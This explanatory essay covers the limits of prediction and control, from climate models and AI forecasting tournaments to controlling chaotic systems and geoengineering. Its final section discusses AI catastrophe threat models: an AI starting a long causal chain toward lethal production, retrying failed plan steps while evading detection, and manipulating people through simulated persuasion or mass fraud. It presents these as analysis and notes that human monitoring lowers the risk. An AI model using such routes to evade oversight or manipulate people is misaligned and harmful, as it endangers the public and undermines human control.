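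A superintelligence could design better models and choose better places to measure the ocean, but it could not measure the temperatures that no ship recorded in 1870, though shells and sediments preserve some of that information. Weather forecasters can check thousands of past forecasts against what happened. No one has observed the modern AMOC collapse, so a superintelligence's forecast of one would have no real test until the collapse was due.

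### A digital twin of the Earth

In 2022, the European Union launched Destination Earth, a programme to build *digital twins* of the planet, which are detailed simulations for testing decisions. One twin forecasts extreme weather a few days ahead. Another simulates decades of climate in boxes 5 to 10 km wide, fine enough to show many individual storm systems. It can also simulate recent weather in a warmer world, so a city's residents could see how a heatwave they remember might feel after another degree of warming.

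Shrinking the boxes from 100 km to 5 km takes about 8,000 times as much computation, because each layer of air then has 400 times as many boxes and the time steps must be about 20 times shorter. Shrinking them further to 50 metres, which would begin to capture low clouds, would multiply the computation by another million, even without adding layers. For now, the twin has to approximate the clouds that cause much of the uncertainty about warming.

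AI could let climate models run with less computation. In a *hybrid* model, the usual equations calculate how the air moves, and a neural network estimates the effect of clouds and other small features. A full *emulator* replaces all the equations with a network. Once trained, it can simulate decades quickly enough to repeat the run many times, but it must also be accurate in a climate absent from its training data.

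### AI models in a warmer world

Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, compared eight AI models trained on weather from 1979 to 2014. Each model simulated the atmosphere using real sea temperatures up to 2024. Most reproduced the average climate better than a conventional model did, although the conventional model had not been trained on the same records. Some of the AI models underestimated the warming trend.

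The researchers then raised every sea temperature by 2 or 4 °C. In physical models, this warms the land more than the sea. Two of the AI models, NeuralGCM and DLESyM, gave roughly the same result, but three others predicted that the land would cool, which is implausible. One possible cause is that some models fill in the missing sea temperatures over land with fixed values, but this doesn't explain all the differences.

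The test excluded carbon dioxide as an input because its level rose so steadily that a network could infer the date from it and memorise when past events happened. This probably worsened at least one model's results, since a similar version that included carbon dioxide had captured the warming trend. But a network that uses carbon dioxide only to infer the date has not learned how the gas affects the climate.

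Other 2026 tests used conditions that really occurred. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tested an ocean emulator on a simulation of the Earth 6,000 years ago. The emulator reproduced the large-scale patterns and the seasons but was less successful with the ocean's interior. More training reduced its ordinary errors but did not always improve its results on this test. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) trained simple networks to predict rainfall in the cooler season and tested them in the warmer one. In three of four regions, the networks that did better on this test also performed better under four decades of climate change. Leading hybrid models got significantly worse when the season changed, but splitting the problem into physically sensible parts helped.

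Despite these failures, AI may still be able to learn the climate's response. All eight models in the comparison had learned from a few decades of Earth's history, and developers can add simulations of much warmer worlds. But as with the AI models of forests, matching a simulation doesn't prove that a model matches the Earth, as Beucler and colleagues note.

### What "modelling the planet" can mean

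A superintelligence would use a model of the planet mainly to predict what would happen under different conditions. For a given path of emissions, it could probably predict global warming within a much narrower range than we can today, because the main gaps in our knowledge concern clouds and aerosols, which people can still study. It could give the odds of different amounts of rainfall in one valley in 2080.

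A superintelligence's predictions would be least reliable for changes with no precedent, such as an attempt to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. They would also be a poor guide to how close to a tipping point it is safe to go. Anyone trying to keep the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) running would do better to leave a wide margin than to calculate the last safe year.

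## How much does more intelligence improve forecasts of human events?

A region's temperature in the 2090s depends heavily on what people emit before then, and a lake's future depends on whether someone dams its river or lets in an engineered alga. Forecasting nature decades ahead therefore requires forecasting what people will do. Forecasting tournaments give the best measure of how much ability improves forecasts of human events, because amateurs, professionals and AI systems answer the same questions about elections, wars and prices.

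### Scoring a probability

A 70% forecast may still be good even if the event doesn't happen, so tournaments average scores over many questions. The *Brier score* for one question is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The 70% forecast scores $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if the event happens and $0.7^2 = 0.49$ if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

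A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probability they really believe. Let $p$ be the best probability anyone could give with the available information, and $q$ the one the forecaster reports. The expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), and one who says 100% can expect 0.30. The extra 0.09 is the forecaster's own error, which better reasoning can reduce to zero, but the 0.21 remains however good the reasoning is. Organisers can measure only the total, so a score alone doesn't show how close a forecaster is to the best possible expected score.

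*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) had a Brier score of 0.081 on a benchmark called ForecastBench, and the AI model GPT-4.5 had 0.101, where lower is better. If the best possible forecast for every question was 9% or 91%, even those forecasts would score about 0.081 on average, so the superforecasters had room to improve only if the best possible forecasts were closer to certainty.

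### From 20 points behind to almost level

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. It uses a different proper rule, based on logarithms. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

$$100 \ln\frac{b}{h}$$

where $b$ and $h$ are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. The bots would score about −20 by giving 50% to something that the professionals had given 61%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bots' average score in each comparison:

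| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' summer lead of 0.26 points is far too small to show that they were better. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The best individual bot outranked six of the ten professionals in summer, up from one in spring. Adding more bots to the bot team made it worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

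On 5 September 2026, bots took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition that no AI had won before, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A Cup has only about fifty questions, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* warns that luck plays a large part in any such contest. Two people had beaten every bot in the previous Cup.

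In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on one-off events. But the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

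Another weakness of market questions is that forecasters can copy the market. *The copier line*, a critique of the benchmark, found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that an AI that follows market prices will also follow them when traders overreact to the news. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is reasonable. The Metaculus comparison is better evidence of parity, because Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

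### Are trained people already near the ceiling?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They argue that machines far outperform people only at tasks where human limitations matter a great deal, such as chess, where people calculate slowly. In their view, geopolitical forecasting has a high "irreducible error", and people are already close to that limit. They admit that their prediction is imprecise, because they are unsure how much to allow for minor human faults such as poor calibration (giving 80% to things that happen 70% of the time, for example).

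The results so far fit this prediction, but they would also fit if AI were about to overtake people. The bots gained almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, then about one more by summer, a change that could easily be chance. *AI and Its Consequences* had given a 60% probability that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained people at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. Whether it did depends on the comparison, because the best bot beat most of the professionals individually in summer 2026 but did not beat them as a team.

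Daniel Reeves, who helped compare prediction markets with simple statistical models in 2010, also expects a plateau. The study covered American football, baseball and the box office takings of films. As Reeves recounts in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, the markets were only slightly more accurate than the simple models. He thinks most events people want to forecast are about as hard to predict as next month's weather, so AI might become slightly better than the best people but not dramatically so. (He allows that a true superintelligence might be different.)

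The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten) that sport is a bad guide because leagues try to make teams evenly matched. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than answering 50% every time. On Metaculus, professional forecasters beat that baseline by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. So humans can already predict about three times as much there as the sports study would suggest.

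Alexander puts the chance of large further gains in forecasting at about 70%. He estimates the limit by analogy with other advances, including the lead of chess programs over the best human players. If a market run by skilled forecasters gave 50% to an event that was going to happen, the best possible AI would on average give it 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the analogy. These are rough guesses, and chess may be a poor comparison because nothing in the game is hidden or random.

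Even the smallest of those gains could be worth a lot to someone who uses it often. Suppose a trader wins 54% of bets at even odds and stakes 8% of their money each time. After a thousand independent bets, they would typically have about 25 times their starting money, ignoring fees and the effect of their bets on prices. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) argues that superintelligent machines would be only marginally better than people at prediction, but it concedes that small advantages can add up. It estimates that a chess player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60–70% of games.

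Reeves also disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what a plateau in forecasting would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasting is typical of many tasks in which people are near the limit. Reeves thinks it is the exception, and that AI will become vastly better than people at most other things. He compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill, and argues that an AI's failure to master the game would not show that AI was harmless.

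### How to recognise a plateau

Settling the question with more tournaments of the present size would take a long time. According to Metaculus, the margin of error in the spring tournament was about 3.6 points on 99 questions, so a ten-point lead would be obvious in one tournament. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a one-point lead would take about $99 \times 3.6^2 \approx 1{,}300$ questions, or 13 such tournaments.

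A better test is whether AI can tell apart events that experts consider equally likely. Suppose that professionals give 80% to each of a hundred events and 80 of them happen. Their average Brier score is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, and their calibration is perfect. Now suppose an AI gives 95% to half of the events and 65% to the other half, and these percentages also turn out to be right. Its score is

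$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.65 \times 0.35}{2} \approx 0.14$$

The professionals' uncertainty would then have been partly epistemic, because the AI found differences they had missed. If successive AI models kept getting better at mathematics and programming but could not divide the events any further, that would be evidence of a ceiling. The evidence would be stronger if the models used different sources, since models that read the same news might all miss the same clue.

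Forecasting further ahead would also help. In 2015, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters were as good 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 60 days ahead at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Greater human ability therefore extended foresight about fivefold, at least within a year. If AI could forecast as well 300 days ahead as superforecasters do 60 days ahead, then superforecasters were not near the limit of foresight. Most tournament questions resolve within a few months, so there is little evidence yet about long-range planning, where Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, for example, expect AI to have less of an advantage.

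The bots still make avoidable mistakes, which is one reason to expect at least some further progress. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who has worked with the AI company Preseen, notes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that they can't read some web pages that people can, and are sometimes too confident. They also do research in half an hour that would take him a week. He infers that they are not close to their limit, though fixing these faults might bring only small gains.

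### What 160 teams could not predict

The clearest evidence for a low ceiling comes from forecasts of individual lives. An American study has followed thousands of children born in large cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict how these families were doing when the children were 15. The teams had nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. For half of the families, they also had the age-15 outcomes to train their models.

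The teams predicted six outcomes, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether the main carer had lost a job. The organisers scored them against a forecast that predicted the average for every family. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship (trouble paying for basics such as food and rent), and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means that the typical error was $\sqrt{0.8}$, or about 89%, of the error from guessing the average.

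Complicated methods added little accuracy. The organisers also built a simple model with four inputs: the mother's education, race and marital status when the child was born, and a measure at age nine that was closely related to the outcome. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than this model. The teams also tended to fail on the same families, and the size of their errors depended more on the family than on the method.

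That pattern might suggest that the teams had reached the limit, but they could also have shared the same shortage of data. In 2024, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. They divided the expected error into two parts:

$$E\big[(Y - \hat f(x))^2\big] = \text{Var}(Y \mid x) + E\big[(\hat f(x) - E[Y \mid x])^2\big]$$

Here $x$ is everything in a family's record, $Y$ is the outcome and $\hat f(x)$ is the prediction. The first term on the right is how much outcomes vary among families with identical records. Such families can differ in things the researchers never asked about or measured badly, and in events after the child turned nine. The second term, *learning error*, arises because the model was trained on too few examples to find the best possible rule. About 2,100 families are very few for learning how 13,000 variables combine.

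A superintelligence could reduce the learning error by using everything else people have recorded about childhood and poverty. It could reduce some of the first part by asking better questions. But if a child's grades fell because a parent died when the child was twelve, a questionnaire at age nine couldn't have recorded the death, though it might have shown that the parent was ill. We can't tell from the challenge how large each part is, so it sets no firm limit on how accurate a forecaster with better data could be.

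Forecasters can update their probabilities for a war or an election as news arrives, whereas in the challenge the information stopped six years before the outcome. But complicated models have disappointed in political science too. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined studies in which machine learning appeared to predict civil wars much better than older statistical methods. They found that the models' training data contained information about the answers. When they corrected this, the advantage disappeared.

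### Forecasts that change what people do

Storms don't read weather forecasts, but people do, and their response can make a forecast wrong. Suppose that 1,000 people live near a lake, and a website publishes how many of them it expects at the beach on Sunday. People dislike crowds, so a higher forecast keeps more of them at home. If the website publishes the number $x$, the number who go is

$$F(x) = 800 - 0.6x$$

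Without a forecast, 800 people would go. If the website publishes 800, only 320 will go. If it corrects the forecast to 320, then 608 will go. But if it publishes 500, then 500 will go. A forecast with $F(x) = x$ is called *self-consistent* because it stays true after people have reacted to it.

Now suppose everyone follows a stricter rule, going if the forecast is 500 or less and staying at home otherwise. If the website publishes 500 or less, all 1,000 people will go. If it publishes a higher number, nobody will. Any forecast it publishes will be wrong, even if its operators know exactly how people will behave. The crowd is much like the device Ismael imagined, which acts against any prediction revealed to it. The operators could still write down the right number and keep it secret.

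The two cases differ because the second response jumps. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a self-consistent forecast must exist if the response changes continuously with the forecast. On a graph of the beach example, $F(x)$ is an unbroken line that starts at or above 0 on the left and ends at or below 1,000 on the right, so it must meet the diagonal where $F(x) = x$. Real crowds usually respond fairly smoothly, because people differ in how much crowding they will tolerate.

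There can also be more than one self-consistent forecast. Suppose a bank's customers react to an influential forecaster. If the forecaster puts the bank's chance of failing below 30%, they leave their money in it and the real chance is 5%. If the forecaster says 30% or more, they rush to withdraw it and the real chance is 95%. Forecasts of 5% and 95% would both be accurate, so the forecaster can't choose between them on accuracy alone.

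AI forecasts may already be having effects of this kind. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that customers use its forecasts in trading decisions and that this is probably having a small impact on markets. To find a self-consistent forecast, an AI has to predict how people will respond to it, which is harder than the usual tournament question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the odds of a stock market crash, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. That test is about a year old, and the institute is preparing a new one.

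### Opponents who try to be unpredictable

Rivals have a reason to make themselves hard to predict. Suppose a convoy can take a fast road or a slow one, and an enemy can ambush only one of them. A delivery is worth 3 by the fast road, 1 by the slow road and nothing if the enemy intercepts it. If the convoy always takes the fast road, an enemy who forecasts well will always ambush it there.

Suppose instead that the convoy chooses at random and takes the fast road with probability $x$. If the enemy waits in the north, the average delivery is worth $1 - x$, and if it waits in the south, $3x$. The convoy does best against a clever enemy by making these equal:

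$$1 - x = 3x, \quad\text{so}\quad x = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The average delivery is then worth 0.75 wherever the enemy waits. Even a superintelligent enemy that worked out this strategy could do no better, unless it could see the result of the random choice before picking a road. But the convoy gives up a lot to be unpredictable, since with no enemy it would deliver 3 every time.

People are bad at choosing randomly without help. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger at Bell Labs built a simple machine that guessed a player's next choice between two options from patterns in earlier rounds. It won slightly more than half of nearly 10,000 rounds against visitors and colleagues. A superintelligence would presumably find many more patterns in how a general or a negotiator behaves. An opponent could remove those patterns by rolling a die, but only when several options were good enough to leave to chance.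 If a government can afford only one way to defend a border, a rival that knows its budget can predict what it will do.

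## Can an agent control what it cannot predict?

Jeffrey Heninger concluded from the pinball calculation that there is a limit to how well even a superintelligence could play. No one can predict the ball for more than about twelve bounces, so no one can plan a strategy that works consistently. Gwern replied that real players refute this. Experts catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, so it rarely enters the chaotic part of the board. According to Gwern, the best players can keep a ball in play for days and stop mainly because they get tired.

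Heninger had described the same technique, so the two agree about the physics. They disagree about whether a limit on prediction also limits results. In Heninger's calculation, the player launches the ball once and then does nothing. A player who could touch the ball after every bounce would need to predict only one bounce ahead. An error of one millimetre grows to about five millimetres over one nearly head-on bounce.

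Gwern claims more generally that fast reactions, good predictions and strong interventions can substitute for one another. A robot hand at the University of Tokyo wins at rock-paper-scissors without predicting its opponent's choice. Its high-speed camera detects the shape the person's hand is taking, and the robot forms the winning shape within milliseconds. Choosing at random, which protected the convoy from a clever forecaster, doesn't help against this robot.

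### Correcting errors before they grow

A one-line system shows why fast correction helps so much:

$$x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) + w(t)$$

Here $x$ is how far an object is from where the agent wants it, in millimetres, $u$ is the agent's push, and $w$ is a random disturbance of up to 1 mm in either direction. If the agent does nothing, the distance doubles at every step, and after 20 steps the disturbances can move the object as far as $2^{20}-1$ mm, or about a kilometre. Planning all the pushes in advance (*open-loop control*) doesn't help, because the agent can't predict the disturbances.

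With *feedback control*, the agent measures $x$ at every step and sets $u = -2x$. This push cancels the doubling, leaving $x(t+1) = w(t)$, so the object is never more than 1 mm from $x = 0$. The agent can now predict where the object will be next year, but not which pushes it will need to keep it there.

This only works if the measurements are recent. If they are $d$ steps old, the disturbances since then have grown, and the object can stray by up to $2^{d+1}-1$ mm. With a delay of ten steps, that is about two metres. The agent's pushes also have to be strong enough. Suppose its strongest push is 100 mm and the object is 102 mm away. The distance doubles to 204 mm, and the push and a lucky disturbance together reduce it by at most 101 mm, so the object ends up at least 103 mm away and never comes back.

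The agent also needs to know what its pushes do, but only roughly. If they are really $k$ times as strong as it believes, then

$$x(t+1) = 2(1-k)\,x(t) + w(t)$$

and errors still shrink whenever $k$ is between 0.5 and 1.5. In the fish pond that Frigg and colleagues imagined, by contrast, a much smaller error in the rule ruined an eight-week forecast. But if a push works backwards ($k=-1$), the agent's corrections make the error grow fourfold at each step. Two agents can also spoil each other's work. If each tries to cancel the whole error without allowing for the other, the effect is the same as $k=2$, and the error doubles again at every step while swinging from side to side.

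### Holding a chaotic system still

Around 1950, the mathematician John von Neumann gave a talk at Princeton about using computers to manage the weather. The physicist Freeman Dyson later summed up the idea as "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* explains that this wording is Dyson's, though people often attribute it to von Neumann. Dyson thought von Neumann was wrong. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* (Dubé and Després, 1999) quotes his argument that small disturbances turn one chaotic motion into another, never into a stable one.

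Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed in *Controlling Chaos* that small pushes can keep a chaotic system in a regular cycle. Such a system typically contains infinitely many cycles that it could repeat forever, but the slightest disturbance knocks it off them. As the system wanders, it eventually passes close to any given cycle. The controller waits for this and then uses small pushes to keep the system there.

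The fish pond has a cycle of the simplest kind. Its rule was $r_{t+1} = 4r_t(1-r_t)$, so a pond that is exactly 75% full stays 75% full. If it is off by a small amount $d$, and the keeper adds or removes an amount of fish $u$, the next week's error is

$$d_{t+1} = -2d_t - 4d_t^2 + u_t$$

When $d$ is small, the squared term hardly matters, so this is the one-line system with a minus sign, and the keeper should set $u = 2d$. If the keeper can move fish worth at most 1% of the pond's capacity each week, the method works only when $d$ is within 0.005 of zero, and the population takes about 136 weeks, on average, to wander that close. The first correction leaves an error of at most $4 \times 0.005^2 = 0.0001$, so the keeper hardly has to move any fish after that. A keeper who could move ten times as many fish each week would wait only about 14 weeks.

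Ott and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations, where smaller nudges meant a longer wait. Occasional large disturbances also knocked the system off its cycle, and the controller had to wait for it to return. The controller can estimate what it needs from past measurements, so it doesn't need the system's equations. The method also lets the controller choose among many cycles and switch between them with small nudges, whereas small nudges change a stable system only slightly. Physicists soon confirmed the method in an experiment.

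Better prediction can shorten the wait. Errors in the pond double each week on average, so the effect of a 1% nudge grows to the size of the whole pond in about seven weeks. A keeper with precise counts and the right rule could choose a nudge that brings the population to 75% in about that time. In 1990, Troy Shinbrot, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed how to steer chaotic systems this way.

### Steering the weather

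An agent that nudges the weather by less than its measurement error can't tell whether the nudge will prevent a storm or cause one. This follows from the forecast-horizon formula. A nudge of size $\nu$ takes a time $\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\nu}$ to grow to a size $\Delta$ that matters, while an agent whose measurements are off by $\delta_0$ can predict only $\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$ ahead. If $\nu$ is smaller than $\delta_0$, the nudge takes effect after the forecast has failed. Takemasa Miyoshi, a weather researcher at RIKEN, discusses this problem in *A duality principle for chaotic systems*.

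Repeated nudges can control a system that is unpredictable over long periods. In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) used Lorenz's three-equation model from 1963. When plotted, the model's state traces a butterfly shape, circling one wing for a while before switching to the other at irregular times. The researchers tried to keep it on one wing. Their controller received only noisy measurements of the state, every eight steps. It made three forecasts from slightly different estimates, and if any of them switched wings, it nudged the system at each step until the next measurement. It calculated the direction of the nudge from the difference between a forecast that switched and one that didn't.

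Each nudge was about a sixth as large as the typical error in the controller's estimate of the state. Even so, the controller kept the system on one wing for 8,000 steps in 39 of 40 trials, although its forecasts reached only about 300 steps ahead. It still needed fairly good forecasts, and mostly failed when they reached less than about 190 steps ahead. It succeeded in only two trials with nudges less than half as large, and in 21 with nudges ten times as large.

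In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (2023), Sun, Miyoshi and Richard used small nudges to prevent extreme events in a 40-variable model, even when the controller couldn't observe some of the variables. The real atmosphere has far more variables, and a butterfly-sized nudge would act alongside countless unmeasured disturbances of the same size.

A more realistic test used a simulated tropical cyclone. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025), Sawada, Minamide and colleagues let a controller remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air near the storm. Every hour for three days, it took new measurements, made 100 one-hour forecasts and calculated where drying the air would best weaken the storm. The best places were about 250 km from the centre. Drier air there weakened the thunderstorms that surround the eye and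 supply the heat that drives the wind. The storm weakened in every version of the experiment except the one that restricted the interventions most.

The controller could work on less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time, compared with the roughly 100,000 that an earlier study had estimated for cooling the ocean. But drying 1,000 square kilometres of air by the required amount would mean removing about 300,000 tonnes of water vapour, and the target area moved from hour to hour. The controller also had unrealistically good information. It measured wind, temperature and humidity every 10 km across the storm, and its forecasts came from the same model that generated the storm. Sawada and colleagues don't claim the method would be practical.

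It has also been hard to show that real interventions worked. In 1961, an aircraft dropped silver iodide into Hurricane Esther, and another aircraft then measured weaker winds near the eye. The United States went on to seed more hurricanes in Project Stormfury, but researchers eventually found that unseeded hurricanes often go through similar changes. No one could observe how Esther would have changed without seeding, so the weaker winds did not show that the silver iodide had worked.

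A Japanese research programme aims to find ways of reducing heavy rain by 2050. Testing many small interventions in physics-based models is slow, so *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses AI weather models to search for them. But current AI weather models don't reproduce the fast growth of very small errors, so they may misjudge interventions that rely on that growth.

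A superintelligence could improve the forecasts and find better places to intervene, but it would still need machines that could reach the storm and move enough water or heat. It might do better to limit hurricane damage in a way that doesn't depend on any particular hurricane's path. Gwern suggests that someone could change tax and insurance rules decades in advance, so that fewer people build houses on the coast.

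### Living controllers

Fisheries managers already use feedback to make up for poor forecasts. In 2009, managers on Canada's Fraser River expected more than 10 million sockeye salmon to return, but only about 1.5 million came. Because they count the fish arriving each summer, they noticed the shortfall and kept the commercial fishery closed.

Small changes can also control a chaotic population, at least in a laboratory. In 2001, Robert Desharnais and colleagues reported an experiment with flour beetles, whose numbers fluctuate chaotically in some conditions. They used a model to find when the population was most sensitive. Adding a few adults at those times kept the beetles' numbers well below their usual peaks, but adding them at other times did not.

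Nobody can count every insect in an orchard each week, so farmers sometimes bring in a predator to control a pest. A predator that eats only the pest acts as a feedback controller, because it multiplies when the pest does and declines when the pest is rare. In the late 1880s, a sap-sucking insect from Australia was destroying California's citrus trees. The US government imported a ladybird that eats it, and within about two years the pest had almost disappeared. In the 1940s, growers sprayed the insecticide DDT, which killed the ladybirds, and the pest came back.

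The method fails badly when the predator prefers other food. In 1935, officials released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to the beetles but spread across northern Australia, where they poison the native animals that try to eat them. Officials also released a predatory snail on Pacific islands to control another introduced snail, and it wiped out dozens of native snail species. By the time anyone could measure these effects, the predators were impossible to remove. In terms of the one-line system, the agent pushed in the wrong direction and couldn't stop.

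Evolution can also undo a successful intervention. In 1950, Australian scientists released a virus that killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Milder strains soon spread more successfully because infected rabbits lived longer, which gave mosquitoes more time to pass on the virus. The rabbits evolved resistance too. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's article says that other agents are similarly hard to control because they can notice a small nudge and correct for it. In either case, the controlling agent would have to keep intervening, as Australia did when it later used a second rabbit virus.

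### Cooling the planet

Von Neumann also hoped people could change the climate. *Climate Modification Schemes*, a history from the American Institute of Physics, quotes a 1955 article in which he suggested that thin layers of coloured matter on ice could melt it and change the local climate. Most current proposals aim to cool the Earth instead. In *solar geoengineering*, aircraft would spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo showed that the basic effect is real, cooling the planet by about half a degree for a year or so.

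The particles fall out within a year or two, so the operators would have to keep replacing them and could adjust the amount each time. In 2017, Ben Kravitz and colleagues tested this kind of feedback in a climate model. Each year, their controller compared the simulated temperatures with the targets and changed how much sulphur dioxide it injected at four latitudes. It kept three quantities close to their targets: the global average temperature, the difference between the northern and southern hemispheres, and the difference between the equator and the poles.

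But with four adjustable amounts, the operators can set at most four independent quantities, so they couldn't also set the rainfall in every country. A government that disliked its new rainfall might start spraying on its own. If two governments each tried to cancel all the warming without allowing for the other, they would cool the planet too much.

Feedback on the climate would also be slow. Natural fluctuations change the global average temperature by about 0.1 °C from year to year. Suppose that a cautious trial cools the planet by 0.05 °C. The uncertainty in an average over $N$ years is about $0.1/\sqrt{N}$, so for the cooling to be twice as large as the uncertainty,

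$$N = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.1}{0.05}\right)^2 = 16 \text{ years}$$

The trial would take even longer to reveal an effect on rainfall in one region, because natural fluctuations there are larger. A bigger trial would give an answer sooner but do more harm if something went wrong. A superintelligence could learn more from each year's data by looking for the expected pattern of cooling across the globe, but it couldn't remove the fluctuations.

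The operators could not simply stop if they had used the particles to hide a lot of warming. The carbon dioxide would still be in the air, so most of that warming would return within a decade or two, much faster than it would have built up without the particles. Miyoshi and Sun contrast their goal with geoengineering, which they say could have unexpected and irreversible side effects. They want to change the weather only within its natural range, such as by shifting heavy rain away from a city.

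### When correction comes too late

Feedback can replace long-range foresight only if the agent can respond before a problem outgrows its tools. If a deviation grows at rate $\lambda$, the agent can first detect it at size $s$, and the agent can no longer correct it above size $U$, then the time available is

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{U}{s}$$

This is the forecast-horizon formula with different limits. Suppose the engineered alga reaches the lake and doubles every two days. If sampling can detect 100 cells per litre and a treatment works on up to 100,000, the managers have about 20 days, or ten doublings, to find and treat it. With weekly sampling, they would have at least 13 days to act after finding the alga, but with monthly sampling they might find it too late. A test a thousand times more sensitive would extend the total from 20 days to about 40.

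A superintelligence could save much of the time people now spend interpreting samples and agreeing on what to do. It would save less time where most of the delay is physical, as when a laboratory has to grow the cells in a sample before it can identify them. If the alga took years to start spreading, the managers would have to keep sampling for years, long after most people had stopped worrying about it.

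Some actions cannot be corrected. No one can bring back an extinct snail, and a self-reproducing organism may be impossible to recall once it has spread. An agent considering such a release would need to predict the response beforehand, test it somewhere enclosed, or choose a method it can stop. For example, some governments fight insect pests by releasing sterile males, which mate with wild females but leave no offspring. If this causes an unexpected problem, the government can stop the releases, and the remaining sterile males will die within weeks.

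## What do limits on prediction imply for catastrophic risk from AI?

An AI that can check its results and correct its mistakes needs much less foresight than one that must get everything right in advance. How much limits on prediction protect people therefore depends on how an AI would cause a catastrophe. It might start a long chain of events that it has foreseen in detail. It might design a powerful technology that works with little testing. Or it might win ordinary contests for money, votes or territory because it is faster and better informed than its rivals. Chaos could make the first route impossible without stopping the AI from winning such contests.

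### Long chains of events

AI Impacts retells a story that circulates among people who worry about AI. An AI confined to one computer says something that makes a person use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a series of events too complicated for any human to follow, which ends with factories producing something that can kill everyone. Heninger and Johnson call this ridiculous because the plan will depend on something chaotic at some point. They add that few people's concerns about AI are based on this story.

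A long plan is much more likely to work if the planner can retry the steps that fail. Suppose a plan has 50 steps, and each works 90% of the time. The chance that all of them work the first time is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. If the AI can try each step up to three times, the chance of success rises to 95%. But if each failed attempt has a 10% chance of exposing the plan and ending it, the chance of success falls to about 55%. If people notice half of the failures and stop the plan, it falls to about 7%. Limits on prediction therefore reduce the risk most when people are watching for failed attempts.

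The same applies to persuasion. An AI might try to manipulate someone by testing thousands of sentences on a simulated copy of their brain and using the most effective one. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain could make this impossible, and that there may be a fairly low limit on how persuasive anyone can be. They suggest comparing this limit with the most effective brainwashing people have achieved, but did not make the comparison themselves. However, a fraudster doesn't need to know how any particular person will respond. If one person in 10,000 agrees to help, a message to ten million people will recruit a thousand.

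### Does long-term strategy reward intelligence?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that intelligence has diminishing returns in long-term strategy. They accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, and that someone may build an AI that pursues its own goals over years. But that AI would compete with people who use AI tools for shorter tasks, such as writing software. They imagine two companies, one run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They doubt that the second would have much of an advantage.

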